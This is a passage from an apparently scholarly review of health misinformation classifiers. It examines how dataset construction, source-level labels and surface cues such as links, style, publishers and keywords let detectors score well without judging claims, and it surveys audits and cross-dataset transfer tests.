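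The classifier by Upadhyay and colleagues reached 90.8% accuracy on health pages from the Schwarz and Morris collection. They used 130 of these pages, 80% of them credible, while the replication followed the same relabelling rule but had only 80 pages. With text alone, accuracy was 78.3%, below the 80% that would come from calling every page credible. Adding the HTML tags raised it to 86.9%. The tags contain no medical claims, so this gain must come from how the pages are built. The team also used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class. If they did so before splitting the data, information from the test pages would have leaked into training.

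Upadhyay, Pasi and Viviani (2022), in *Vec4Cred*, extended the model with keywords from the pages that a page links to and with part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. On the CLEF pages, accuracy was 74.1% without the new inputs, 80.2% with the keywords, 82.3% with the part-of-speech tags and 82.6% with both. The best scores on the other two collections were 90.9% for the Schwarz and Morris pages and 99.7% for Sondhi's.

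The larger gain thus came from grammar. "Vaccines prevent measles" and "Vitamins prevent measles" have identical part-of-speech tags, so the tags cannot help decide which is true. They may still help judge whether a page is reliable, for instance by revealing that it consists of personal testimonials. Upadhyay and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found many personal pronouns in fake news. They call their task "health misinformation detection", but their labels are credibility ratings and HON certificates, so the scores do not measure how well the model detects false claims.

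In *Online Health Search Via Multidimensional Information Quality Assessment*, Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2024) used design and readability more directly. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on the Schwarz and Morris ratings. Its features included a readability index that estimates the years of education a reader needs, a PageRank score, and the number of style definitions in the page's stylesheets, which they meant to estimate how much effort went into the design.

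Zhang and colleagues combined the forest's output with a list of HON-approved sites and used it to rank web pages for 32 health questions. They scored the ranking by its similarity to an ideal list of helpful pages minus its similarity to an ideal list of harmful ones. The score was −0.003, so the ranking favoured harmful pages about as much as helpful ones. They partly blame the order of labelling, because the assessors judged credibility only for pages they had already found useful. A credible page on the wrong subject could therefore rise to the top. That would explain why the ranking resembled neither ideal list, but it doesn't obviously explain why helpful pages had no advantage over harmful ones.

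### Vaccine pages on Twitter

Shah, Surian and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Appraising the Credibility of Vaccine-Related Web Pages Shared on Social Media*, had experts apply an explicit checklist. Three investigators judged 474 pages by whether each one:

1. presents information based on objective, scientific research
2. gives adequate detail about the level of evidence
3. describes uncertainties and limitations
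4. avoids exaggerating or misrepresenting the evidence
5. provides context for the research
6. uses clear, non-technical language
7. is open about sponsorship and funding.

Pages that met up to two criteria counted as low credibility, those that met three or four as medium, and those that met five or more as high. The first and fourth criteria relate most directly to accuracy, and the sixth concerns only style.

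The team trained three kinds of classifier to predict each criterion from the text. Random forests did best overall, with accuracies between 92% and 94%. A recurrent neural network was 86.5% accurate on the third criterion but had an F1 of zero, because it correctly identified none of the pages that described their uncertainties. The team also combined the best classifier for each criterion. The combined classifier was 78.3% accurate at assigning pages to the three levels, and more than 96% of the pages it labelled as low credibility were labelled correctly. That precision does not measure how many low-credibility pages it missed.

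Shah, Surian and colleagues also looked for terms that were unusually common in either low-credibility pages or the other pages. Their examples are "her", "son", "autistic", "right" and "allowed" for low-credibility pages, and "institute", "phase", "placebo", "countries", "improve" and "tropical" for the others. Because most of these terms are general, they argue that the sample captures general patterns rather than a few repeated topics.

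General words can still be shortcuts, and none of these eleven terms expresses a claim by itself. "Her" and "son" suggest a personal story, which is a matter of style. "Right" and "allowed" suggest the topic of individual choice. "Autistic" comes closest to a claim, because of the false belief that vaccines cause autism, but pages that refute this belief also use the word. "Institute", "phase" and "placebo" are research terms, so they are partly legitimate evidence for the criteria on research and evidence. "Countries" and "tropical" indicate a topic, and "improve" could appear in a claim of benefit or in many other sentences.

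The sampling may have strengthened the association between research terms and credible pages, because the team oversampled pages that cited research articles on vaccines to find enough credible ones. A detector trained on this sample might rate a parent's accurate account of her son's measles as not credible and a false article about a placebo trial as credible. The term analysis can't show whether it would, because it only counts words in labelled pages. Finding out which words the random forests used requires inspecting the trained models.

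The team then applied the classifier to all 143,003 vaccine pages collected from Twitter posts between January 2017 and March 2018. It rated 11.9% of them as low credibility. These pages received 14.7% of the retweets but 9.3% of the potential exposures, which the team estimated by adding the follower counts of everyone who shared a link. More than 200 of the pages could each have reached a million users. Shah, Surian and colleagues consider the method too imprecise for judging individual links but useful for finding communities that mostly see low-credibility pages.

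Random errors would partly cancel out in such totals, but errors from a shortcut would not. If the classifier relied on family stories, it would find communities where parents write about their children, whatever those parents say about vaccines.

Afsana, Kabir and colleagues took a similar approach to health news in *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles* (2020). They used 1,720 news stories and press releases that expert reviewers at HealthNewsReview.org had graded on ten criteria, and their classifiers were 84% to 90% accurate, depending on the criterion. One criterion asks whether a story adequately quantifies the benefits of a treatment, yet the team deleted all numbers from the text before extracting features. The classifier for this criterion must therefore have used the surrounding words, which may well go along with careful reporting but can't show whether the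 numbers are there.

### Automated HONcode checks

Some criteria for page reliability require only that a particular item be present, which a program can check. Boyer and Dolamic (2015) built such a program at HON and described it in *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*. They trained classifiers on extracts that HON's reviewers had saved as evidence that a site met a principle, and compared the classifiers' results with a senior reviewer's judgements on 27 sites.

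With the better of two word-weighting methods, the program had a precision of 100% and a recall of 69% for contact details. For authority, which concerns the authors' qualifications, precision was 85% and recall 52%. The program did worst on justifiability, which concerns the support for a site's claims, with a precision of 42% at best. The program ignored numbers, so it missed dates such as 07/07/2012 when they had no explanatory text. Classifying single sentences instead of whole pages raised recall for dates from 24% to 95% but lowered precision from 100% to 77%.

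To assess the privacy principle, HON's reviewer read the site's privacy statement and checked whether the site followed it, for example in its use of cookies. The text classifier had only the statement, so it could not check whether the site complied.

In *Automated Credibility Assessment of Web-Based Health Information*, Bayani, Ayotte and Nikiema (2023) repeated the exercise with newer models and looked for four items on each page. The table gives their BERT classifier's F1 score for each item, and the last column lists what a reader would still have to check.

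| Criterion | Item on the page | F1 | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Name and degree of an author or reviewer | 0.97 | Whether this person wrote or reviewed the page |
| Complementarity | Reference to a doctor or emergency services | 0.90 | Whether the rest of the page discourages treatment |
| Attribution | Date of the last update | 0.99 | Whether the advice is up to date |
| Justifiability | Scientific references | 0.97 | Whether the references support the claims |

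The HONcode also requires a balanced description of the health content, but Bayani and colleagues left this out because it needs fact-checking. BERT scored highly at finding the items they included, but the study couldn't test whether those items separate sound pages from misleading ones, because all 538 pages came from 43 websites that a company had already verified.

The team used keyword searches to assess principles that apply to a whole site. These were 97% accurate for privacy policies and 82% for contact information, but only 51% for financial disclosure and for advertising policy. Many sites of well-known organisations, including public and international ones, publish no such information. A detector that treated disclosure as a sign of reliability would give these sites lower scores.

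The study's second BERT classifier may also have learned a shortcut. The team trained it to find sentences that discourage readers from seeing a doctor. Such sentences are rare on real websites, so the team had GPT-4 write them. The classifier found 72% of these sentences, with a precision of 97%, but it could have learned to recognize GPT-4's style as well as the message. Testing it on discouraging sentences written by people would help show how much it relies on that style.

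### When form is part of the label

Eisenstein tests features of restaurant reviews by asking whether changing a word would change the correct label, and the same test can be applied to features of web pages. Deleting the author's name and degree from a page changes its correct label for the HONcode authority criterion, so a detector for that criterion can legitimately depend on names. The deletion doesn't make the page's advice any less true, so a detector of false claims that depended on names would be using a shortcut.

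Suppose someone turns the calm vitamin C post from the measles example into a web page and adds an invented doctor as the reviewer, today's date, three real but irrelevant references and advice to consult a doctor. The page would pass all four of the 2023 checks, although its central claim is still false and dangerous. Adding these items takes a few minutes, and a language model can also write text that meets such a checklist. An accurate hospital page without a date or named author would fail two of the checks.

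Link counts, stylesheets and sales vocabulary are less clearly part of what the label measures. No HONcode principle requires many internal links or an elaborate design. These features help a classifier only as long as they correlate with what the annotators judged. A detector can therefore use shortcuts even when it is presented as measuring only page reliability. In Sondhi's collection, the word "miracle" could predict the label partly because the researchers had used it as a search term to collect pages.

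### How well reviewers agree

Page ratings also depend on who applies the criteria. The three investigators in the vaccine study all rated a shared subset of the pages. Their kappa was 0.89 for separating low-credibility pages from the rest but 0.46 for all three credibility levels, so they disagreed mostly about how credible the other pages were. The classifier's accuracy on the three levels was 78.3%, but some of its errors may be on pages that another investigator would have labeled differently.

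Boyer and Dolamic measured agreement among three senior HONcode reviewers on 36 websites. Kappa was about 0.75 for authority and for the presence of references, but 0.46 for justifiability. For complementarity it was −0.11, although the reviewers gave the same answer in 80% of comparisons. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high here because nearly every rating was positive. The two figures imply that reviewers answering at random, with the same share of positive ratings, would have agreed about 82% of the time.

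In these results, raters agreed more on authority and references than on whether a site justified its claims. Authority and references are also easier for a program to find and for a misleading site to add, so high agreement on a checklist does not guarantee that it measures accuracy.

### Interpreting feature scores

Most of these studies compare a detector's score with and without a group of features. If adding the group improves the score, the group contains information about the labels in that collection that the detector wasn't getting from its other inputs. If the score doesn't improve, the group may be uninformative or may duplicate another one. For example, sales terms appear both in Sondhi's commercial features and in the word frequencies. The training method also affects the score, since rescaling raised the word detector's accuracy by 15 points without adding any information about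 the pages.

None of these studies, published between 2012 and 2024, tests directly for a shortcut by rewriting pages or by reversing the link between a cue and the labels. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They trained on one collection and ranked pages from another, but the task and the measure also changed. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues planned to train on one collection and test on another. If the word detector trained on Sondhi's pages did much worse on CLEF pages than one trained on CLEF pages, it would have learned something specific to Sondhi's collection. An invariance test that adds and removes miracle-cure language could then show whether that language was responsible.

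## Audits of training data and trained models

Sondhi's team reported using "miracle cure" as a search term to collect its pages, a problem that no test score would have revealed. Auditors look for such problems in the data or in the trained detector. They first measure which properties of the texts predict the label, such as words, length, links, topic, date or source. They then check whether each predictive property has any bearing on the truth of the claim.

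A common measure for the first step is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose half of 1,000 posts are true, and the word "cases" occurs in 200 posts, 180 of them true. Its PMI with the label "true" is ln(0.18 / (0.2 × 0.5)) = 0.59, close to the maximum of ln 2 = 0.69 for balanced labels. In the second step, the auditor would have to judge why the word and the label are linked. The word itself doesn't show whether a post is true, since anyone can invent a case count. Often the link arises because the true posts came from health agencies, which publish case counts every day.

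### Sources of four COVID-19 datasets

Many detectors of COVID-19 misinformation were trained on the same few public datasets, so a flaw in one dataset can affect many published scores. Sun and colleagues excluded 112 articles from their review because the articles overlapped with others in topic or method. They give the example of the many COVID-19 detection studies from 2020 to 2022 that had similar designs and models.

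Four datasets have published descriptions of their sources. Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) describe the dataset for the Constraint shared task at the AAAI 2021 conference in *Fighting an Infodemic*. Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla (2021) describe COVID19-FNIR in *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)*. *CoAID* by Cui and Lee (2020) and *ReCOVery* by Zhou and Ferrara (2020) describe the datasets of the same names.

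| Dataset | True or reliable items | False or unreliable items |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 5,600 tweets from 14 official or verified accounts | 5,100 items from fact-checking sites and social media |
| COVID19-FNIR | Posts from news publishers' verified Twitter accounts | Fact-checked items from Poynter, a journalism institute |
| CoAID (articles only) | 3,565 articles from nine health outlets | 204 articles found through fact-checking sites |
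| ReCOVery | 1,364 articles from highly rated news sites | 665 articles from news sites with very low ratings |

In all four datasets, the two classes come from different places, so any habit of those places can predict the label.

For Constraint, a person read each official tweet and marked it as real if it contained useful information, such as numbers, dates or government policies. The real items average 32 words and the fake ones 22. "Cases", "tests", "total" and "confirmed" are among the ten most common words in the real items, and "trump", "says" and "video" are among the ten most common in the fake ones. Patwa and colleagues stress that the two classes share many important words, but a classifier can still use the remaining words to separate them. A support vector machine that used word counts reached an F1 of 93.3%. It must have relied on vocabulary, because the team had already removed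 links, punctuation and stopwords.

Some of the items labelled fake are in a fact-checker's words. One example is "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19". The original post presumably presented the scene as real, but this sentence is true and exposes the mistake. *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* (2023) includes a clearer example, also labelled fake. The headline begins "Experts Call Out Claims" and reports that experts reject cow dung, cow urine, yoga and traditional Indian medicine as protection against COVID-19 or treatments for it. That item very probably comes from Constraint too, because the collection it belongs to has 4,480 real and 4,080 fake items, exactly as many as Constraint's training and validation sets combined. A detector trained on such items could learn to treat "viral" and "claims" as signs of falsehood, and then flag articles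 that correct rumours.

A word can also be associated with different labels in different datasets. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021) lists the ten most common words for each label in Constraint and in a second set of COVID-19 tweets. In Constraint, "#coronavirus" appears only on the list for fake items, but in the second set it appears on both lists and ranks first on the list for real tweets.

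COVID19-FNIR covers posts from India, the United States and Europe between February and June 2020. Saenz and colleagues removed special characters, which would eliminate exclamation marks but not the difference between a newsroom's tweet and an entry in a fact-checking database.

Researchers still use both datasets. In *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*, Shen (2026) trained BERT on the two together and reports 98% accuracy. Shen describes the misinformation as informal in Constraint and formal in COVID19-FNIR, and argues that the mixture helps the detector to generalise. The mixture should make it harder for the detector to use informal writing as a sign of falsehood. However, the true items in both datasets come from official or verified accounts, so the training data still contain few accurate posts by ordinary people, such as the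 excited vaccine post in the measles example.

CoAID uses source-level labels only for its true articles, which Cui and Lee accepted because they came from outlets such as the Mayo Clinic, WebMD and the World Health Organization (WHO). Fact-checkers had examined the false articles individually. The dataset also contains 454 true and 28 false short claims, taken from the WHO and the website Medical News Today. Some of the true claims are corrections of myths, such as "5G mobile networks DO NOT spread COVID-19". A detector could learn from these to treat negation, or even capital letters, as a sign of truth. It would then be more likely to classify "Vaccines DO NOT prevent measles" as true.

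Another problem with CoAID's released files is that the "title" field holds the headline of the fact-checking article, while a separate field holds the title of the article being checked. For social media posts, the fact-checker's headline is the only text field that Cui and Lee list. A developer who trains a detector on these headlines is using words that the fact-checker wrote after reaching a verdict.

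Every article in ReCOVery takes its label from its publisher. Zhou and Ferrara selected 60 publishers from about 2,000 using ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Reliable sites had a NewsGuard score above 90 out of 100 and a high rating for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check. Unreliable sites had a NewsGuard score below 30 and a factual rating below "mixed". A quarter of NewsGuard's points depend on disclosing information such as a site's owners and authors, so the labels are closer to page reliability than to the truth of individual articles.

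Choosing only extreme sites reduces wrong labels, but it also makes the two classes easier to separate than they are in the news people normally read. Zhou and Ferrara did remove one possible cue by keeping only articles that used an official name for the virus or the disease, so a detector cannot succeed merely by flagging articles that use only a nickname. *MMCoVaR* (2021), a dataset of news about COVID-19 vaccines, also takes its article labels from ratings of publishers.

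### Audits of sources

An audit of general news shows most clearly how much a detector can gain from recognising publishers. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) used NELA, a large collection in which every article carries its site's label. They first split the articles at random, so the same sites appeared in both training and test data. They then assigned each site entirely to either training or test data. In a third experiment, they used the random split again but shuffled the labels among the sites, so that the labels no longer indicated reliability. With balanced classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

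| Classifier and input | Random split | New sites | Random split, shuffled site labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did almost as well with shuffled, meaningless labels as with real ones. It can only have done so by recognising each site from its articles and remembering the label. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise sites instead of judging reliability. However, the shuffled labels show only that the model can memorise sites. The drop of 16.5 points on new sites is better evidence that it did so with the real labels.

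The 80.4% on new sites is still well above chance, so some of what the model learned applies to sites it was not trained on. The score varied between five different splits, from below 60% to above 90%. The model did best on sites whose articles resembled those of training sites with the same label, which suggests that part of what it learned is a style or choice of subjects common to similar sites. Site-level labels can also be wrong for individual articles. Zhou and colleagues cite an accurate Daily Mail report that counts as unreliable in the collection because the whole site does, although it closely matched what highly rated sites published that day.

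ReCOVery has the same weakness as NELA's random split. Its 2,029 articles come from 55 publishers, an average of about 37 each, and Zhou and Ferrara split them at random for their own tests. Wahle, Ashok and colleagues also used random samples in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (2022), and their best score of 0.91 may come partly from recognizing publishers.

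### Audits of keywords and dates

The broadest audit to include health datasets is *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* by Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024). They collected 75 datasets and examined 45 of them closely: 36 of short claims and nine of longer texts. To test for keyword cues, they gave a random forest only the 40 most common words in a dataset, excluding stopwords. They compared its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, with that of random guessing.

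Six claim datasets and six of the nine longer-text datasets failed because those 40 words predicted the label far too well. The failures included CoAID and MM-COVID, both COVID-19 collections. In TruthSeeker2023, a general set of tweets, the words "vaccines", "immunity" and "pfizer" consistently occurred in tweets labelled false. A detector trained on those tweets could flag any post about vaccines, even an accurate one.

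Several COVID-19 datasets passed the test, including Check-COVID, COVID-19-Rumor and FakeCovid. A pass rules out little beyond shortcuts based on the 40 words tested, which don't include rare ones such as a publisher's name. The test also ignores length and punctuation. FakeCovid's pass is especially weak evidence because under 1% of its items are true, so a classifier has very few examples from which to learn what true items look like.

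Thibault and colleagues tested whether dates reveal labels by giving a random forest only the publication date or the first three digits of a tweet's identification number, which depend on when the tweet was posted. Labels were highly predictable from this information in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two general rumour collections, but not in CoAID. One cause of this problem is that rumours come in bursts about single events. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) describes an event with 80 posts, all labelled true, of which 78 contain the name "paul walker". If a developer splits these posts at random into training and test sets, the name alone reveals the label of nearly every test post about the event.

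### Partial-input baselines

The date test is an example of a partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives too little of the input to judge the claim. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that cannot settle whether the claim is true, such as its date, its length or a few common words.
2. Train a classifier on that part alone, with the real labels.
3. Test it on held-out examples, and compare its score with that of guessing and that of a classifier given the full input.

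A high score from a classifier that sees only one part of each article shows that this part carries information about the label in this collection, and that a classifier can reach that score on the test without judging any claims. A high score from dates is always a warning, because a date contains no claim. A title often states the article's main claim, so some of what a title-only classifier learns may be legitimate.

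Zhou and colleagues ran such a baseline on FakeNewsNet, a general collection from fact-checking sites. Word counts from the titles gave an accuracy of about 78%, and BERT reached only 81% using both titles and articles. The words with the largest weights for "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", because many of the unreliable articles were celebrity gossip. On Reddit posts, word counts, which ignore word order, scored 86.9% and BERT scored 86.4%. Since BERT did little or no better than word counts, these tests probably measure little beyond what word counts can capture.

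A low baseline score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Two features may predict the label only in combination, like "not" and "vitamin C" in the four statements about measles, and a baseline given only one of them will score no better than chance. The auditor may also have tested a part of the input that doesn't contain the shortcut.

Researchers apply the same idea to fact-verification datasets by showing the model the claim without the evidence. Many ordinary detectors only ever see the claim. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts judge whether claims from 29 datasets contained enough information to be assessed. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to check without knowing which senator. The experts agreed that at least half the claims could not be assessed without a search for evidence. In CoAID and most of the other claim datasets, over a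 quarter of the claims may be impossible to assess even with a search.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the accuracy a detector can legitimately reach from the text alone. Suppose that half the claims in a balanced dataset are impossible to judge from the text. A detector that judged the other half perfectly and guessed on the rest would reach 50% + 25% = 75% accuracy. If a text-only detector scores 95% on such a dataset, much of the 20-point difference must come from surface cues or from facts about those particular claims that the model had already learned.

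### Word importance in a trained detector

The audits so far examine the data. To examine a detector, researchers often use word-importance methods, which give each word in a text a number for its influence on the output. With word counts and a linear classifier, the number is simply the word's weight multiplied by its count. Neural networks have no such weights for whole words, so the methods have to estimate the influence:

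- Leave-one-out methods delete a word and record how far the detector's score changes.
- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in the word's embedding.
- LIME deletes many random sets of words from the text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

Leave-one-out methods, which estimate the importance of each piece of text by deleting it and measuring the change in the score, can mislead. Suppose a detector gives the maximum score to any post containing "WOW" or "!!!". If a post contains both, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so the method assigns zero importance to each, although together they fully account for the score. Deletion can also change the claim. Removing "not" from "Vitamin C does not prevent measles" makes a true statement false, so a change in the score may be correct.

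To check methods that rank words by importance, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2022) made such models by inserting artificial words into general text data so that the words determined the label. They confirmed that the trained models followed the inserted words, then checked whether each method ranked those words as the most important. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even with the simplest shortcut, a single word. The best method depended on the model and the data, so they recommend repeating the check for each new combination.

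That check requires the researcher to know what to look for, which an auditor usually doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone unaware of them. The methods mostly failed, especially when the planted signal was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Some also pointed to a planted signal in models that did not use it. Neither study used health texts, but tone and sentence rhythm are spread over a whole text much as blur is spread over an image, so they may well not show up in a list of important words. A publisher's name should be easier to spot.

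### Available cues and cues in use

An audit of training data shows only that a cue is available, not that a model uses it. CoAID's most common words predict the label well enough that the dataset fails the keyword test, yet in Cui and Lee's experiments on an early version, a support vector machine using word counts found only 13% of the false articles. The two results come from different texts, since Thibault and colleagues treat CoAID as a set of short claims. The early version also had 135 false articles against 1,568 true ones, so the classifier could achieve high accuracy while flagging few articles as false.

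A data audit can also rate a cue as weak even though a detector can learn it. Wan and colleagues found that sentiment, style, topic and perplexity have similar distributions in the true and false posts of Pheme, the general rumour collection, so an audit would rate sentiment as a weak cue there. But when they trained a detector on selected Pheme posts in which sentiment did predict the label, its accuracy fell to 31.0% in a test with that link reversed. This shows that the detector will use sentiment when it predicts the label in the training data, but not whether a detector trained on ordinary Pheme posts would do so.

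On AntiVax, the vaccine collection, the same detector stayed at 100% when Wan and colleagues reversed the link with style or topic. It fell from 92.7% to 87.3% when they reversed the link with perplexity. The detector evidently depended little on these three cues. It may have relied on particular words, but Thibault and colleagues give no keyword result for AntiVax.

Showing that a trained detector depends on a cue requires changing the input, as in an invariance test. For a detector trained on Constraint, a researcher could write a false claim about garlic once as a forwarded message and once in the style of an official update, with "#covid19" and the word "confirmed", and compare the scores. The posts in Constraint don't allow this comparison, because its official updates come from health agencies and similar accounts and are all labelled real.

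## Tests on new sources, topics and dates

In Constraint, official style and truth always go together, but they may not in posts from elsewhere. In a transfer test, researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another, which may come from a different publisher or platform or cover a different disease or period. A detector that relies on a shortcut may do worse on the new collection.

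It could also do worse because the new items are harder. To isolate the loss, researchers need three scores:

1. a detector trained on collection A and tested on held-out items from A
2. the same kind of detector trained on collection B and tested on held-out items from B
3. the detector trained on A and tested on B.

The loss is the second score minus the third. The first score only confirms that the detector learned to classify A.

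*Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (Suprem and Pu, 2022) reports all three scores for nine COVID-19 collections. Suprem and Pu fine-tuned COVID-Twitter-BERT, a version of BERT further pre-trained on tweets about the pandemic, on each collection and tested it on all nine. The table shows how the detector trained on CoAID performed on six of the collections.

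| Test collection | Trained on CoAID | Trained on the test collection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 0.97 | 0.97 | none |
| Articles ("c19_text") | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Articles ("k_long") | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Tweets ("cov_fn") | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| COVID-CQ | 0.55 | 0.54 | none |

The CoAID detector scored about 0.5 on each of the last three collections. On the "cov_fn" tweets, a detector trained on similar tweets was nearly perfect, so the CoAID detector had learned patterns that did not work on them. On CMU-MisCov19 and COVID-CQ, however, even detectors trained on the same collection scored barely higher. Across all nine collections, detectors averaged 0.86 on the collection they were trained on and about 0.55 on the others.

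Scores can fall sharply even when the subject stays the same. A detector trained on article titles from one collection scored 0.43 on full articles from that collection, while a detector trained on full articles scored 0.98.

### Benchmarks without transfer

Some studies with "generalization" or "cross-corpus" in the title report only tests on data from the same source as the training data. In *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Wahle and colleagues fine-tuned 15 models on 80% of each of five datasets and tested them on the other 20% of the same dataset. Suprem and Pu cite the paper as evidence that detectors do poorly on unseen datasets, although it includes no such test.

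| Dataset | Labels | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoAID | true, false | 0.96 |
| ReCOVery | reliable, unreliable | 0.91 |
| COVID19FN | true, false | 0.83 |
| COVID-CQ | for, against or neutral towards a drug treatment | 0.78 |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 17 categories | 0.58 |

These scores allow only a rough comparison between datasets because the tasks differ so much. Choosing among 17 categories, for example, is harder than choosing between two. In the study, a model's rank depended on the dataset. COVID-Twitter-BERT was the best of the 15 models on CMU-MisCov19 and the worst on COVID19FN, where it scored 0.40. Pre-training on scientific papers about COVID-19 gave no general advantage.

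Recent studies still train and test classifiers on separate parts of the same dataset. Sikosana (2026), in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, removed exact duplicates shared by the training and test sets. A combination of five neural networks then reached a macro-F1 of 0.996 on COVID19-FNIR and 0.927 on Constraint, where a simple linear classifier scored higher, at 0.957. Even without the duplicates, the true and false items come from different sources. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) reports 99.3% accuracy on COVID19-FNIR and 80.4% on a monkeypox dataset, and warns that the first figure does not guarantee good results on other data. The monkeypox figure is also a within-dataset score, so it doesn't measure transfer from one disease to another.

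### Transfer between COVID-19 datasets

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, fine-tuned BERT separately on each of four datasets. The table gives the F1 for misinformation, in per cent, with training sets in rows and test sets in columns. The last row, calculated from class sizes, gives the F1 of a detector that flags everything.

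| Trained on | Infodemic tweets | CMU-MisCov19 | COVID-19-Rumor | CoAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infodemic tweets | 78.7 | 23.4 | 39.7 | 31.9 |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| COVID-19-Rumor | 52.7 | 25.2 | 89.9 | 45.1 |
| CoAID | 47.3 | 29.6 | 76.5 | 91.2 |
| Flagging everything | 46.2 | 30.1 | 79.8 | 40.6 |

(The paper's table appears to swap CoAID's two class sizes. Its totals only add up if 590 items are misinformation, so the last row uses that number.)

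Nine of the twelve transfer scores are below the last row. Flagging everything in COVID-19-Rumor would score higher than the CoAID detector's 76.5%, because two-thirds of that dataset is misinformation. A detector with a low F1 may still have learned something useful, since it may flag too few items but flag the right ones. But without adjustment, these detectors would be of very little use on another dataset. COVID-19-Rumor had passed the keyword test by Thibault and colleagues, so passing that test did not ensure that a detector would transfer.

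In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on the Constraint dataset, where it reached a weighted F1 of 98.1% (the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by the number of examples of each). On a second set of COVID-19 tweets, it scored 33.7%. It flagged 99% of the false tweets but recognised only 20% of the true ones. Its precision was 17%, and 14% of all tweets in the set were false, so a flagged tweet was only slightly more likely to be false than one picked at random.

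Bang and colleagues also trained the model on 64 randomly chosen Constraint items instead of all 6,420. It reached 89.1% on Constraint, so telling the two classes apart there takes very little training. On the second set, it scored 45.5%, about the same as the model before any fine-tuning (46.2%) but better than the detector trained on all the items, so most of what the full training set added was useful only on Constraint.

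Kolluri, Liu and Murthy (2022), in *COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, report the opposite result. Their best detectors, fine-tuned on CoAID, reached 96.6% and 94.6% accuracy on two new collections, while a simpler neural network's accuracy fell from 93% on CoAID to 75% on new data. In both new collections, the false items came from Poynter's fact-checks and the true items from publishers such as the Associated Press and the BBC. CoAID has much the same structure, so a detector that had learned to distinguish fact-checkers' wording from a newsroom's would also have done well on the new collections. The link between cues and labels may have changed too little for this test to show whether the detectors relied on such cues.

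### Possible causes of a loss

A detector may score lower on a new collection because it learned a shortcut. Other possible causes are harder items, different annotation rules, and words the detector never learned.

Scoring a detector trained on the new collection helps to check whether the new items are harder to classify, as with CMU-MisCov19. That score may itself depend on shortcuts in the new collection, so measuring the original detector's loss against it can overstate how much medical judgement the original detector lacks.

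The collections used in the COVID-19 tests often have different labelling rules. In Bang and colleagues' second set, annotators judged how far a tweet appeared to contain false information, while Constraint labelled a tweet "real" only if it came from an official account and gave useful information. COVID-CQ labels the author's opinion, recording whether a tweet supports a drug treatment. Suprem and Pu found regions of embedding space where true items from one collection were close to false items from another. Different labelling rules could produce this pattern, but so could a style that is associated with truth in one collection and falsehood in the other. Researchers could separate these causes by relabelling a sample of the new collection under the training collection's rules.

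If a test changes the claims but keeps the labelling rules fixed, different rules cannot explain a fall in performance. *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021) used this approach with COVID-19 tweets, assigning all tweets about a given false claim to either the training data or the test data. Performance still fell significantly on unseen claims, and unfamiliar vocabulary is one possible explanation.

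New vocabulary alone may do detectors little harm, and in general news a change of publisher can matter more than a change of subject. In *Yesterday's News* (2024), a study of general news, detectors trained on earlier events did no worse on articles about COVID-19, despite many new terms. The study suggests that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about other events. Detectors did somewhat worse on unseen publishers and topics, and much worse across political lines. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, fell by 0.37 when detectors trained on centrist or left-leaning articles were tested on right-leaning ones. Zhou and colleagues' detector also lost accuracy on new sites.

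Even after ruling out the other causes, a transfer test does not identify the cue, as an invariance test can.

### WhatsApp messages and domain alignment

The best-known health datasets consist of tweets and news, so private messages are a useful contrast. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* fine-tuned four models on its 950 Brazilian messages. BERTimbau, pre-trained on Portuguese, had the highest macro-F1 at 0.71, followed by BERTuguês at 0.66, the biomedical BioBERTpt at 0.63 and RoBERTa at 0.58. Labelling every message as not misleading would score about 0.41.

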